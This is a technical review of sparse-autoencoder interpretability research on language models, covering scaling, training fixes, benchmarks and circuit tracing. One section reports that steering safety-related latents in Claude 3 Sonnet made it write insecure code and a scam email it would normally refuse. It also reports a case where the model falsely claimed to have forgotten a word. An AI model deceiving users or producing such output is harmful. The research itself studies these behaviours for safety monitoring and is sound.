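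The main result held up. Of the first eight latents that were not extremely rare, six seemed interpretable, including one for headlines and one for phrases like "and I". About 92% of the latents outside the rare group were spread over many neurons, which supports the claim that the method finds structure not visible in individual neurons. But Nanda described the check as anecdotal, and eight latents rated without blinding are not enough to confirm Anthropic's scores. The code also had a bug that let the lengths of the decoder's columns drift, with unknown effects on the other results.

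Nanda also found a reason to keep the encoder and decoder separate. Cunningham and colleagues had used one matrix for both, so each latent detected and rebuilt its feature along the same direction. In Nanda's autoencoder, the encoder and decoder directions had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5. When features overlap, the best direction for detecting one of them has to limit interference from the others, so it can differ from the direction the feature adds to the activation.

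About 60% of the latents were each active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these rare latents had encoders pointing in the same direction. A second autoencoder with a different random start had the same direction too. When Nanda prevented the autoencoder from using it, the rare latents shared a new direction instead. Nanda never worked out what the direction meant. One reader suggested that these latents were gradually becoming inactive. On this account, training pushes a useless latent towards whatever direction activates it least, and then hardly changes it because it is so rarely active. Nanda found this explanation fairly persuasive.

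The problem also occurred outside the replication. Templeton, Batson and Henighan later wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, that most latents in very wide autoencoders ended up in this state. This made larger dictionaries harder to build.

### What the results left open

By the end of 2023 there was good evidence that small language models contain directions, spread over many neurons, that each respond to one recognisable thing and affect the output accordingly. The evidence that such directions account for most of what a model does was much weaker.

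When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so this is a large increase from changing one layer. Bricken and colleagues reported that their main dictionary recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution, which means the reconstruction did 21% as much harm as deleting the MLP's activations. Their largest dictionary, trained with a weak sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5%.

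Using deletion as the baseline somewhat inflates these percentages, because deleting the activations harms the model so much. Nanda's autoencoder recovered 92%, but replacing every activation with the same average recovered 25%. Measured against that baseline instead, the autoencoder recovered about 89%. Anthropic's group also found that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP could reach similarly high figures, so a high percentage doesn't show that the dictionary has captured the original layer's features.

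Nobody had a good way to tell whether a dictionary was right. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide training. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but it didn't track how readable the latents were. They relied instead on several rough signs, including their own inspection, and wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. The Conjecture team had hoped that the right penalty would produce a visible change in the loss. Cunningham and colleagues saw only a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, which they took as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists.

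Both groups wanted to try larger models, and the Anthropic group expected much of the remaining difficulty to be engineering. For an MLP with 10,000 neurons, an autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters. Finding rare features might also require a large part of the model's training text, so Bricken and colleagues shared the Conjecture team's concern about cost.

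## Scaling to production-size models, 2024 and 2025

In May 2024, about eight months after its one-layer results, Anthropic published a dictionary 256 times larger than its previous largest. Templeton and colleagues studied the finished chat model Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling to customers, and did not disclose the model's size.

The researchers took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP has neurons, so training takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract concepts. They also suspected that large models spread some features over several layers, a problem they call cross-layer superposition. Using the residual stream only partly avoids this problem, because at the midpoint it combines the parts of a feature added by earlier layers but not those added by later ones.

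### Choosing the size of the dictionary

The compute needed to train an autoencoder is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. A fixed amount of compute can therefore train an autoencoder with many latents briefly or one with fewer latents for longer. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations and found which gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. The lowest loss fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of compute cut it by about the same percentage. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also followed power laws, with latents growing somewhat faster. The group used these scaling laws to set the length of its largest training run and to narrow down the learning rates.

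It trained three dictionaries, and counted a latent as dead if it was not active on any of 10 million tokens:

| Latents | Dead | Live, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The largest autoencoder had eight times as many latents as the second largest, but only about four times as many live ones. The test may overcount dead latents, since a latent for something that occurs once in 50 million tokens would usually be classed as dead.

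### What the latents responded to

The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic later used in a public demonstration called Golden Gate Claude, responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages. When Anthropic ran the model on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, this latent had the highest average activity of any in each language. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

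Another latent responded to mistakes in computer code. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs. When the group fixed it at three times its highest observed value, the model produced an error message for correct code. At a large negative value, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output the code would have produced without it. The group doubted that this one latent covered every kind of error.

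These examples are hand-picked. For a fairer test, the group drew 100 latents and 100 MLP neurons at random and used Claude 3 Opus to score them with the simulation test. The latents scored significantly higher on average. Most latents were also not copies of neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

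The group had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how often a latent activates when its concept is present. A simple program could identify Arabic script and so provide correct answers to check the latent against, but nobody has such a program for sarcasm or deceit. A developer who wants to use a latent as an alarm needs to know how many cases it misses, and the label alone doesn't show this.

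### Latents related to safety

Templeton and colleagues also found latents for insecure code, hidden backdoors, flattery, secrecy, manipulation, scam emails and biological weapons. Adjusting several of them changed the model's behaviour as their labels suggest. The model wrote a program that copied text into a block of memory one byte too small when the insecure-code latent was set to five times its highest observed value. It wrote a fraudulent email that it would normally refuse to write when the scam latent was turned up.

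In one case study, the group asked the model to forget a word. The model cannot do this, but it replied as though it had. Just before the reply, a latent for internal conflict was active. Fixing that latent at twice its highest value made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget things. A latent for honesty had a similar effect. The group might not have thought to train a probe for internal conflict.

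The group also compared latents with directions computed by subtracting activations on one or a few examples from activations on others. In the cases they tried, they could not interpret these directions, and most did not steer the model as intended. But using so few examples made this a weak version of the method, and the group said the latents' advantage might not hold in practice.

The group claimed only that the safety-related latents were plausibly useful for safety, and left it to later work to show that any of them were. A model's huge and varied training text will include many stories about betrayal and killer robots, so it would be surprising if the model had no latents for them. A model can also have a latent for lying without tending to lie. A latent for dangerous AI was active when someone asked the model about itself, but the model might use that latent to explain that its developers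 had trained it to be harmless.

### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., June 2024) described a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. The team trained it on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. The autoencoder kept only the k strongest latents on each token, which let the team set L0 directly. Only 7% of the latents were dead, a much smaller share than in Anthropic's two larger dictionaries. The team split the autoencoder 512 ways across processors and wrote code to skip zero activations, which in theory reduces the computation by up to a factor of six.

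Gao and colleagues thought it was hard to justify aiming for the lowest loss with a given amount of compute when training autoencoders, as Anthropic had done. A language model's loss directly measures the predictions people want from it. But people train autoencoders to get the latents, and a bigger dictionary can reconstruct activations better without having better latents. The team therefore also trained autoencoders until they stopped improving.

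For sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-4's activations, the number of tokens needed to reach convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Compute per token also grows roughly in proportion to n, so total compute grows roughly as n^1.65, and doubling the number of latents roughly triples it.

The team then fitted a formula for the error at the end of such training:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

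Here L is the squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. With 32 active latents, the formula gives 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.30 for 16.8 million. Making the dictionary 128 times larger therefore removes less than a third of the error. The second figure is an extrapolation, because OpenAI did not have the compute to finish training its largest dictionary in this way.

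The formula's second term does not depend on n, so some error would remain however large the dictionary became. With 32 active latents (k = 32), that error is 0.20. Gao and colleagues had not expected this limit. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress. Each doubling of the dictionary shrinks the first term by about 11% when k is 32 and by about 14% when k is 128.

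In the GPT-4 family, which includes smaller models of the same design, sparse autoencoders trained on larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Their error also fell more slowly as latents were added.

### What GPT-4 loses in reconstruction

The team replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the reconstructions from its largest dictionary and measured how well the model predicted text. The dictionary recovered 98.2% of the model's performance by the older measure, which overstates the quality of any reconstruction because its baseline is the model with those activations deleted.

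Gao and colleagues proposed measuring a reconstruction by how much pretraining compute a language model would need to predict text equally well. With one layer's activations replaced by the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so a small rise in loss can cancel most of the benefit of a long training run. The 10% figure therefore gives a much better idea of how much the dictionary misses than the rise in loss does, and it covers the damage from only one layer.

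Reconstruction is not the main purpose of a dictionary, so the team added three other measures and tested them mostly on GPT-2 small:

- For 61 tasks, such as recognising sentiment or the language of a text, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. This is cheap, but depends on guessing which features the model has.
- They built simple word patterns to describe when each latent is active, and checked for both missed cases and false alarms. Earlier scoring had mostly penalised missed cases. In one example, a unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a description that covered every use of "stop" scored well.
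- They deleted latents one at a time and measured how widely the effects spread over the model's possible next tokens. Deleting a latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of them, compared with 60% for a coordinate of the residual stream.

Scores on these measures generally improved with more latents. A higher k made latents harder to describe with word patterns, but it also narrowed their effects until k came close to the number of dimensions. The team also looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones, and reported that many latents, especially in GPT-4, were still active on unrelated things. It used passages of only 64 tokens, which may be too short to show GPT-4's more interesting behaviour.

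### Open dictionaries for outside researchers

OpenAI released its code, its GPT-2 dictionaries and a website for browsing the GPT-4 latents, but outsiders still could not run their own experiments inside GPT-4 or Claude. In August 2024, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released *Gemma Scope*, a set of dictionaries for Gemma 2, a family of Google models that anyone can download.

Gemma Scope covered every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Each layer of the two smaller models had autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Across 68 layers, three sites and two dictionary sizes, this made 408 autoencoders, and extra sizes at selected layers brought the total to more than 30 million latents. Each autoencoder came in several sparsity levels, for over 2,000 sets of weights.

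Training used more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Each autoencoder processed between 4 and 16 billion tokens. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (roughly 22 million gigabytes) to disk because it wanted to train many autoencoders on the same data. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as running the language model again to regenerate them. Reading the data fast enough was then difficult, so the team built shared servers to feed several training runs at once.

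The dictionaries did worst on multilingual European Parliament proceedings, probably because their training text was mostly English. Dictionaries trained on the original 9-billion-parameter model transferred fairly well to its chat version, where their reconstructions raised the loss only slightly more than those from dictionaries trained on the chat version itself.

In October 2024, a team led by researchers at Fudan University released Llama Scope, a set of 256 dictionaries trained on Llama-3.1-8B, with two sizes at four places in each of the model's 32 layers. The dictionaries at one of the four places are transcoders, which imitate the MLP's computation instead of reproducing an activation. The researchers inspected a sample of latents by hand and could not interpret about 10% of them. Most of the residual-stream dictionaries also worked on the chat version of Llama. The team trained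 the dictionaries only on passages of 1,024 tokens, and on documents eight times as long, the reconstruction error was about 12% higher by the end.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, with an online demo. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and have 188 layers in total. Three sites per layer, two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity make 2,256 autoencoders, and a fine-tuned copy of each for the chat models brings the total to about 4,500. The release also includes transcoders for every layer and larger dictionaries at four layers of each model.

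A further set of dictionaries covers several layers at once, to capture features that a model spreads across them. These take far more resources to train, because a latent in one layer can help reconstruct several later ones, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. The computation would grow equally fast without code that skips inactive latents. McDougall and colleagues saved time by starting from the finished single-layer dictionaries, leaving out latents that closely matched those already taken from an earlier layer. Even so, they trained the type that imitates all of a model's MLPs together only for the two smallest models.

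The list of suggested projects had changed since the first release. McDougall and colleagues were now less excited about new autoencoder designs and more interested in tracing computations through a model and in practical work such as debugging strange behaviour.

### Why rare concepts are expensive

Templeton and colleagues found latents in their largest dictionary for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many. To see what determines whether a concept gets a latent, they chose 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They ran each name through the model and had Sonnet describe the five latents that activated most strongly. A person then judged whether any description was specific to that concept.

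Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often the word for it appeared in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, or roughly once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have an even chance.

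The group tentatively connected this with Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as common as the first. If a dictionary learns concepts roughly in order of frequency, one with ten times as many latents will include concepts ten times rarer. The autoencoder may also need a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, in which case the training text has to grow tenfold too, and the compute a hundredfold. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would then take about 7,000 times the compute. OpenAI's n^1.65 trend gives a lower figure, about 1,500 times. But Gao and colleagues expected their trend to break eventually, because each latent would have almost no examples to learn from.

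Larger dictionaries also use many of their new latents for feature splitting. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The loss encourages this because it is an average over tokens. A new latent that removes 1% of the error on a topic that comes up once in 10,000 tokens lowers the average loss ten times as much as one that removes all of the error on an equally prominent topic that comes up once in 10 million. Lieberum and colleagues note that the sparsity penalty may add to this by favouring combined latents, like the one for the word "the" in physics texts.

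But some of the extra latents are new. Anthropic's two larger dictionaries had latents for earthquakes with no close counterpart in the smallest. The larger of two dictionaries for Llama had a latent for Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller one covered historical movements in general.

A sparse autoencoder may represent a concept through a combination of latents even if the concept has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The combination helps the autoencoder reconstruct the model's activations, but someone searching the latents' labels for New York City would find nothing.

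The group thought its dictionaries probably contained orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet has. It expected that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model did. A complete dictionary is therefore unrealistic with these methods, though a partial one can still be useful if it contains the concept someone needs.

Of the projects below, the two from mid-2024 still have the largest dictionaries. Later projects have mostly used their compute to cover more layers instead of building larger dictionaries. A dash means there is no published figure to compare.

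| Date | Project | Language model | Latents per dictionary | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | One layer, about 200,000 parameters | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion activations |
| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, size undisclosed | 1 million to 34 million | — |
| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, size undisclosed | Up to 16 million | 40 billion tokens for the largest |
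| August 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2 to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion tokens each; in total, over 20% of GPT-3's training compute |
| October 2024 | He and colleagues | Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 32,000 and 128,000 | — |
| December 2025 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | — |

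## Repairs to the training method, 2024 and 2025

Few of the large dictionaries of 2024 and 2025 were trained with the original method, which combined ReLU with a penalty on the sum of the latents. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 used a rule called TopK, Gemma Scope used JumpReLU, and Gemma Scope 2 added Matryoshka training. Researchers introduced these methods to fix specific defects in the original.

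### Shrinkage

The original penalty depends on how strong a latent is, and not only on whether it is active. Suppose a feature is present at strength 1, and one latent of strength f represents it in exactly the right direction. The loss is

(1 − f)² + λf

The slope of the loss, −2(1 − f) + λ, is zero at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, training settles on 0.8, although a value of 1 would give a perfect reconstruction with the same number of active latents. This underestimate is called shrinkage. Every feature loses the same amount, λ/2, so the relative error is largest for weak features. A feature with a true strength of 0.3 is reduced to 0.1, and features with strength 0.2 or below drop to zero.

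A fixed penalty for each active latent would avoid the problem. The best value for an active latent would then be its true strength, a, and training would drop the latent only if a² were smaller than the penalty. With a penalty of 0.04, the cut-off is again 0.2, but a strength of 1 stays at 1. But the number of active latents changes in jumps and is flat everywhere else, so it provides no signal about which way ordinary training should adjust the parameters.

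ReLU adds a difficulty of its own. Write uᵢ for the encoder's raw reading of latent i:

uᵢ = wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ

where wᵢ is the latent's row of W_enc. Suppose interference from other features produces readings of up to 0.3, and the feature itself produces a reading of 1. Lowering the offset cᵢ by 0.3 removes the false readings but also cuts the true one to 0.7.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the decision about whether a latent is active from the estimate of its strength:

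zᵢ = ReLU(vᵢ) if uᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

vᵢ = rᵢwᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ′

Both readings use the same direction wᵢ, with a different scale and offset, so the encoder needs only two extra numbers per latent. The sparsity penalty applies only to the positive part of uᵢ, not to vᵢ. Since the on-off decision gives no training signal, the loss has a third term, which trains the positive parts of the uᵢ to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. This increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%. To keep the comparison fair, the team gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more latents.

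On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated autoencoders eliminated the shrinkage and typically needed about half as many active latents as ordinary autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions equally well. Human raters found their latents at least comparably interpretable, but the evidence for a small advantage was inconclusive.

The team also tested how much of the gain came from fixing shrinkage. They froze the directions of a trained ordinary autoencoder for a one-layer model and learned only new scales and offsets. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap with the new method. Most of the improvement must have come from better encoder and decoder directions, so the old penalty had been distorting the dictionary as well as the feature strengths.

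### JumpReLU

Because its two readings share a direction, a Gated encoder is equivalent to a simpler rule with one threshold θᵢ for each latent:

zᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

In the example above, a threshold of 0.3 removes the interference and leaves the reading of 1 unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues trained these thresholds directly in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), using a loss that adds a penalty of λ for each active latent.

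A tiny change in a threshold almost never changes the result for a single activation, but it does affect the average over many tokens, because some readings lie very close to the threshold. The team estimated this effect from the readings in a narrow window around the threshold. Training raises the threshold if dropping those borderline readings would reduce the penalty more than it would increase the reconstruction error, and lowers it otherwise. The thresholds stay fixed after training, so the same rule works at inference, when the finished autoencoder runs on new text.

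The tests used dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0, JumpReLU disturbed the model's predictions less than Gated autoencoders did, and about as much as TopK or slightly less. Five raters found latents from all three types of autoencoder similarly interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called their method a mild improvement.

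### Setting the number of active latents

With either penalty, researchers who want an L0 of 50 usually have to train several autoencoders with different values of λ and see which comes closest. TopK, which Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013, removes the penalty and fixes the number instead:

zᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ is among the k largest readings on that token, and 0 otherwise

The loss is then just the squared error, which doesn't push the strengths of active latents toward zero. Gao and colleagues tested this by keeping each autoencoder's choice of active latents and searching for the strengths that would reconstruct the activation best. The best strengths were higher on average than the actual ones for ReLU autoencoders, but not for TopK autoencoders. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap between the two types, which agrees with the result for Gated autoencoders.

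At inference, the autoencoder can keep using TopK or switch to a fixed activation threshold. The threshold works equally well as long as it leaves fewer than k latents active on average. Above that, it reconstructs less accurately than TopK because the autoencoder has overfitted to the k used in training. Training with both k and 4k, with the 4k loss weighted at one eighth, removed this gap.

A remaining weakness of TopK is that it uses the same number of latents, k, on a full stop as on a difficult technical term. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to a whole batch, so that BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest readings across n tokens. For example, if k = 2 and a batch has two tokens, with readings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 on the first and 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on the second, TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.8 from the first and 0.6 and 0.2 from the second.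 BatchTopK keeps 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 from the first and only 0.6 from the second.

At inference, a token's code should not depend on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore recorded the smallest positive value kept in each of many batches, which would be 0.6 here, and averaged these values to get θ. The finished autoencoder applies the JumpReLU rule with θ as the threshold for every latent.

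In practice, the number of active latents in BatchTopK ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels, but it disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest level, k = 16. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether the latents were interpretable. Their method is still in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses it for every dictionary.

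JumpReLU autoencoders can also be trained toward a chosen L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the sparsity penalty with λ(L0/target − 1)², which is smallest when L0 equals the target.

### Dead latents

A latent learns only from tokens on which it is active. If a weight update leaves it inactive on every token, ReLU passes back no gradient that could revive it. The same happens to a latent that TopK never selects. Large dictionaries make this more likely because each latent is active on fewer tokens. With 16.8 million latents and 32 active per token, the average latent is active on one token in about 524,000. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures.

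Bricken and colleagues had reset dead latents. Gao and colleagues instead relied mainly on two measures. One was to start each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that the latent at first detected the same direction it added to the reconstruction. The two directions could then diverge during training.

The second measure was an auxiliary loss. During training, the team flagged any latent that had been inactive for about 10 million tokens. On each token it took the flagged latents with the highest readings, typically 512 of them, and used them to reconstruct the error e = x − x_hat that the active latents had left. If ê is their attempt, the extra term is

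α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. This pushes dead latents towards whatever the dictionary is missing. It adds about 10% to the computation, and with both measures in place only 7% of the latents in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead. JumpReLU autoencoders had few dead latents without any such term.

Researchers were still using the auxiliary loss in late 2026. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to transcoders that share one budget of active latents across layers. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), at most 3 of 16,384 latents were dead at any recorded point in training. But dead latents can still be a problem when L0 is very low. On the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), they increased at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss, especially in Matryoshka autoencoders. Many of these latents still activated occasionally, but too rarely to count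 as alive, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution.

### Absorption

Feature splitting is fairly harmless if the narrower latents together respond to the same inputs as the broad one they replace. Chanin and colleagues found a less visible problem, feature absorption, while studying how language models represent the first letter of a word. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, a latent that seemed to respond to words beginning with S did not activate on "short". A latent specific to "short" activated instead, and its direction also contained the first-letter information.

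The loss rewards this for the same reason that it can favour a single latent for "the" in physics texts. Suppose the model stores "begins with S" along a direction p and "short" along a direction q, at right angles to p, each with strength 1. On the word "short" the activation is p + q. There are two ways to build the dictionary:

| | Columns | Code for "sun" | Code for "short" | Penalty on "short" |
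|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | p and q | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2λ |
| Absorbed | p and (p + q)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, √2) | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, but the absorbed one has a lower sparsity penalty. Merging the two directions loses no information because "short" always begins with S. The encoder can keep the first latent inactive on "short" by using the direction p − q, whose dot product is 1 with p and 0 with p + q.

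The repairs for shrinkage leave the incentive for absorption intact. Penalizing the number of active latents instead of the sum of their strengths still favors absorption, because the absorbed code has one active latent and the separate code has two. Under TopK, absorption frees a place for another latent. Chanin and colleagues examined hundreds of dictionaries and found that changing their size or sparsity was not enough to solve the problem.

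Absorption is hard to notice from a latent's label. Every passage that activates the S latent contains a word beginning with S, so the label looks correct unless someone also checks S words that do not activate it. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, information can be present even when its latent is inactive. A detector built on the S latent would miss "short", and deleting the latent would not remove the model's information about that word's first letter. Absorption is also one reason to doubt that latents are the units the model itself uses.

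### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to discourage absorption. Their dictionaries are nested like Russian dolls. The first m₁ latents form a small dictionary, the first m₂ a larger one that includes it, and so on up to the full size. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it, and the loss adds up the errors:

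loss = ‖x − x_hat(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x_hat(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x_hat(m)‖²

Here x_hat(m₁) is the reconstruction from only the first m₁ latents. BatchTopK controls the sparsity, and the training objective also includes an auxiliary loss for dead latents.

Suppose the S latent belongs to the small dictionary and the "short" latent only to the larger one. On the word "short", an absorbed S latent is inactive, so the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and has an error of ‖p + q‖² = 2. If the S latent is active, the error is ‖q‖² = 1. The larger dictionary can reconstruct the activation perfectly either way. Absorption now adds 1 to the loss, which counts against the benefit of using one fewer active latent. This discourages absorption only if the general latent belongs to a smaller dictionary than the specific one. If both first appear at the same level, the original incentive for absorption remains.

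Nested dictionaries reconstruct somewhat less accurately, because the early latents have to be useful by themselves and cannot specialise purely to serve the full dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B the difference was small. The dictionaries also showed less absorption, and they did better when researchers tried to detect a concept with a few latents or to erase it without affecting others. *SynthSAEBench* also found that an auxiliary loss designed for the nested structure left fewer dead latents and gave better autoencoders, especially at low L0.

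### What better reconstruction is worth

Most of these methods had aimed for a lower error at a given L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warned in *Jumping Ahead* that nobody knew how well such measures tracked usefulness. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) addressed the question with *SAEBench*, a set of tests that they ran on more than 200 autoencoders of different designs, sizes and sparsity levels. Besides reconstruction and automatically written labels, the tests cover:

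- Sparse probing, which measures how well a handful of latents can detect a known concept.
- Absorption, using the first-letter task.
- Removing a false cue. A classifier learns to recognise professions from examples in which profession and gender go together, and the test measures whether deleting the gender latents makes it rely on profession.
- Targeted deletion, which checks that removing the latents for one class harms the detection of that class and not of others.
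- Editing one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, while leaving its other attributes alone.
- Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model without damaging the rest.

Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on the practical tests. The clearest case was Matryoshka autoencoders, which did slightly worse than their rivals on traditional measures such as reconstruction error but were substantially better at separating concepts. This advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

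The number of active latents, K, also matters more than one might guess from a smooth reconstruction curve. Lamsiyah and colleagues highlight an experiment in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) that used artificial activations built from 128 known features in 42 dimensions. Half of the activations combined three features and half combined 20. A feature counted as recovered if some latent matched its direction with a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. A TopK autoencoder with 8,192 latents recovered 98.4% of the features when K was 20, but only 24.2% when K was 30 and 23.4% when it was 50.

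Part of the explanation may be that no activation contained more than 20 features, so a K above 20 always left some latents with no feature of their own to represent. This can't be the full explanation, because a K of 20 was already far too high for the activations with three features, and recovery was still almost perfect.

Chen and colleagues proposed a different method, which adjusts each latent's offset until the latent is active on a chosen share of the data, with different shares for different groups of latents. On the same data, it recovered every feature when the chosen shares covered the true share of about 9%. It recovered 3.9% of the features when every chosen share was 1% or lower. This method also depends on a good guess about the features, which nobody can check against true values in a real language model.

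## From features to circuits, 2024 and 2025

A list of active latents does not show how a model reached its answer. Suppose a language model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its latents for Texas and Austin are both active. The model may have worked out the state first and then its capital, or it may have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, in which case the Texas latent played no part in the answer. To find out, researchers have to trace which latents affect which others. They call a network of these causal links from input to output a circuit.

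Tracing a circuit through an MLP is hard because a latent's direction usually involves many neurons. The Arabic latent of 2023 had sizeable components on 27 neurons. Each neuron applies a non-linear function, so the effect of one latent depends on what else is active. If a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the strengths of two latents, raising a from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 when b is 1, but has no effect when b is 0.

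An experiment on one sentence gives little evidence about how a model processes other sentences. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical test in which a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent. The test would not show whether English surnames also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames always do.

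### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) measured connections between autoencoder latents on chosen inputs. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M. They then built a graph with a node for every latent at every token. The graph also included nodes for the reconstruction errors, which accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance, so that the nodes together added up to the model's exact activations.

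One of their tasks was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The teacher is" and "The teachers are". For each node, the team wanted to know how much the model's preference for "are" would change if that node alone took its value from the plural sentence. Running the model once per node would take too long, so they used an estimate:

effect ≈ slope × (plural value − singular value)

The slope is how fast the preference changes as the node's value changes, and one backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all nodes. A slope taken at a single point can be misleading, as it would be for the neuron above, so the team combined slopes from ten points between the two values.

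*Sparse Feature Circuits* tested each circuit by fixing everything outside it at its average value and measuring how much of the behaviour survived. Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the behaviour, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to preserve half. The comparison favours the latents, because an error node counts as one node but contains 512 numbers. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

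Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to make a classifier rely less on gender. They trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, its accuracy was only 61.9%. A person then read through the latents in the classifier's circuit and deleted those that seemed to concern gender. This raised accuracy to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after retraining, without anyone having to collect examples of male nurses or female professors.

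### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the MLP itself. A transcoder has the same two halves as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the MLP's input x, and training pushes its result, y_hat, towards the MLP's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − y_hat‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

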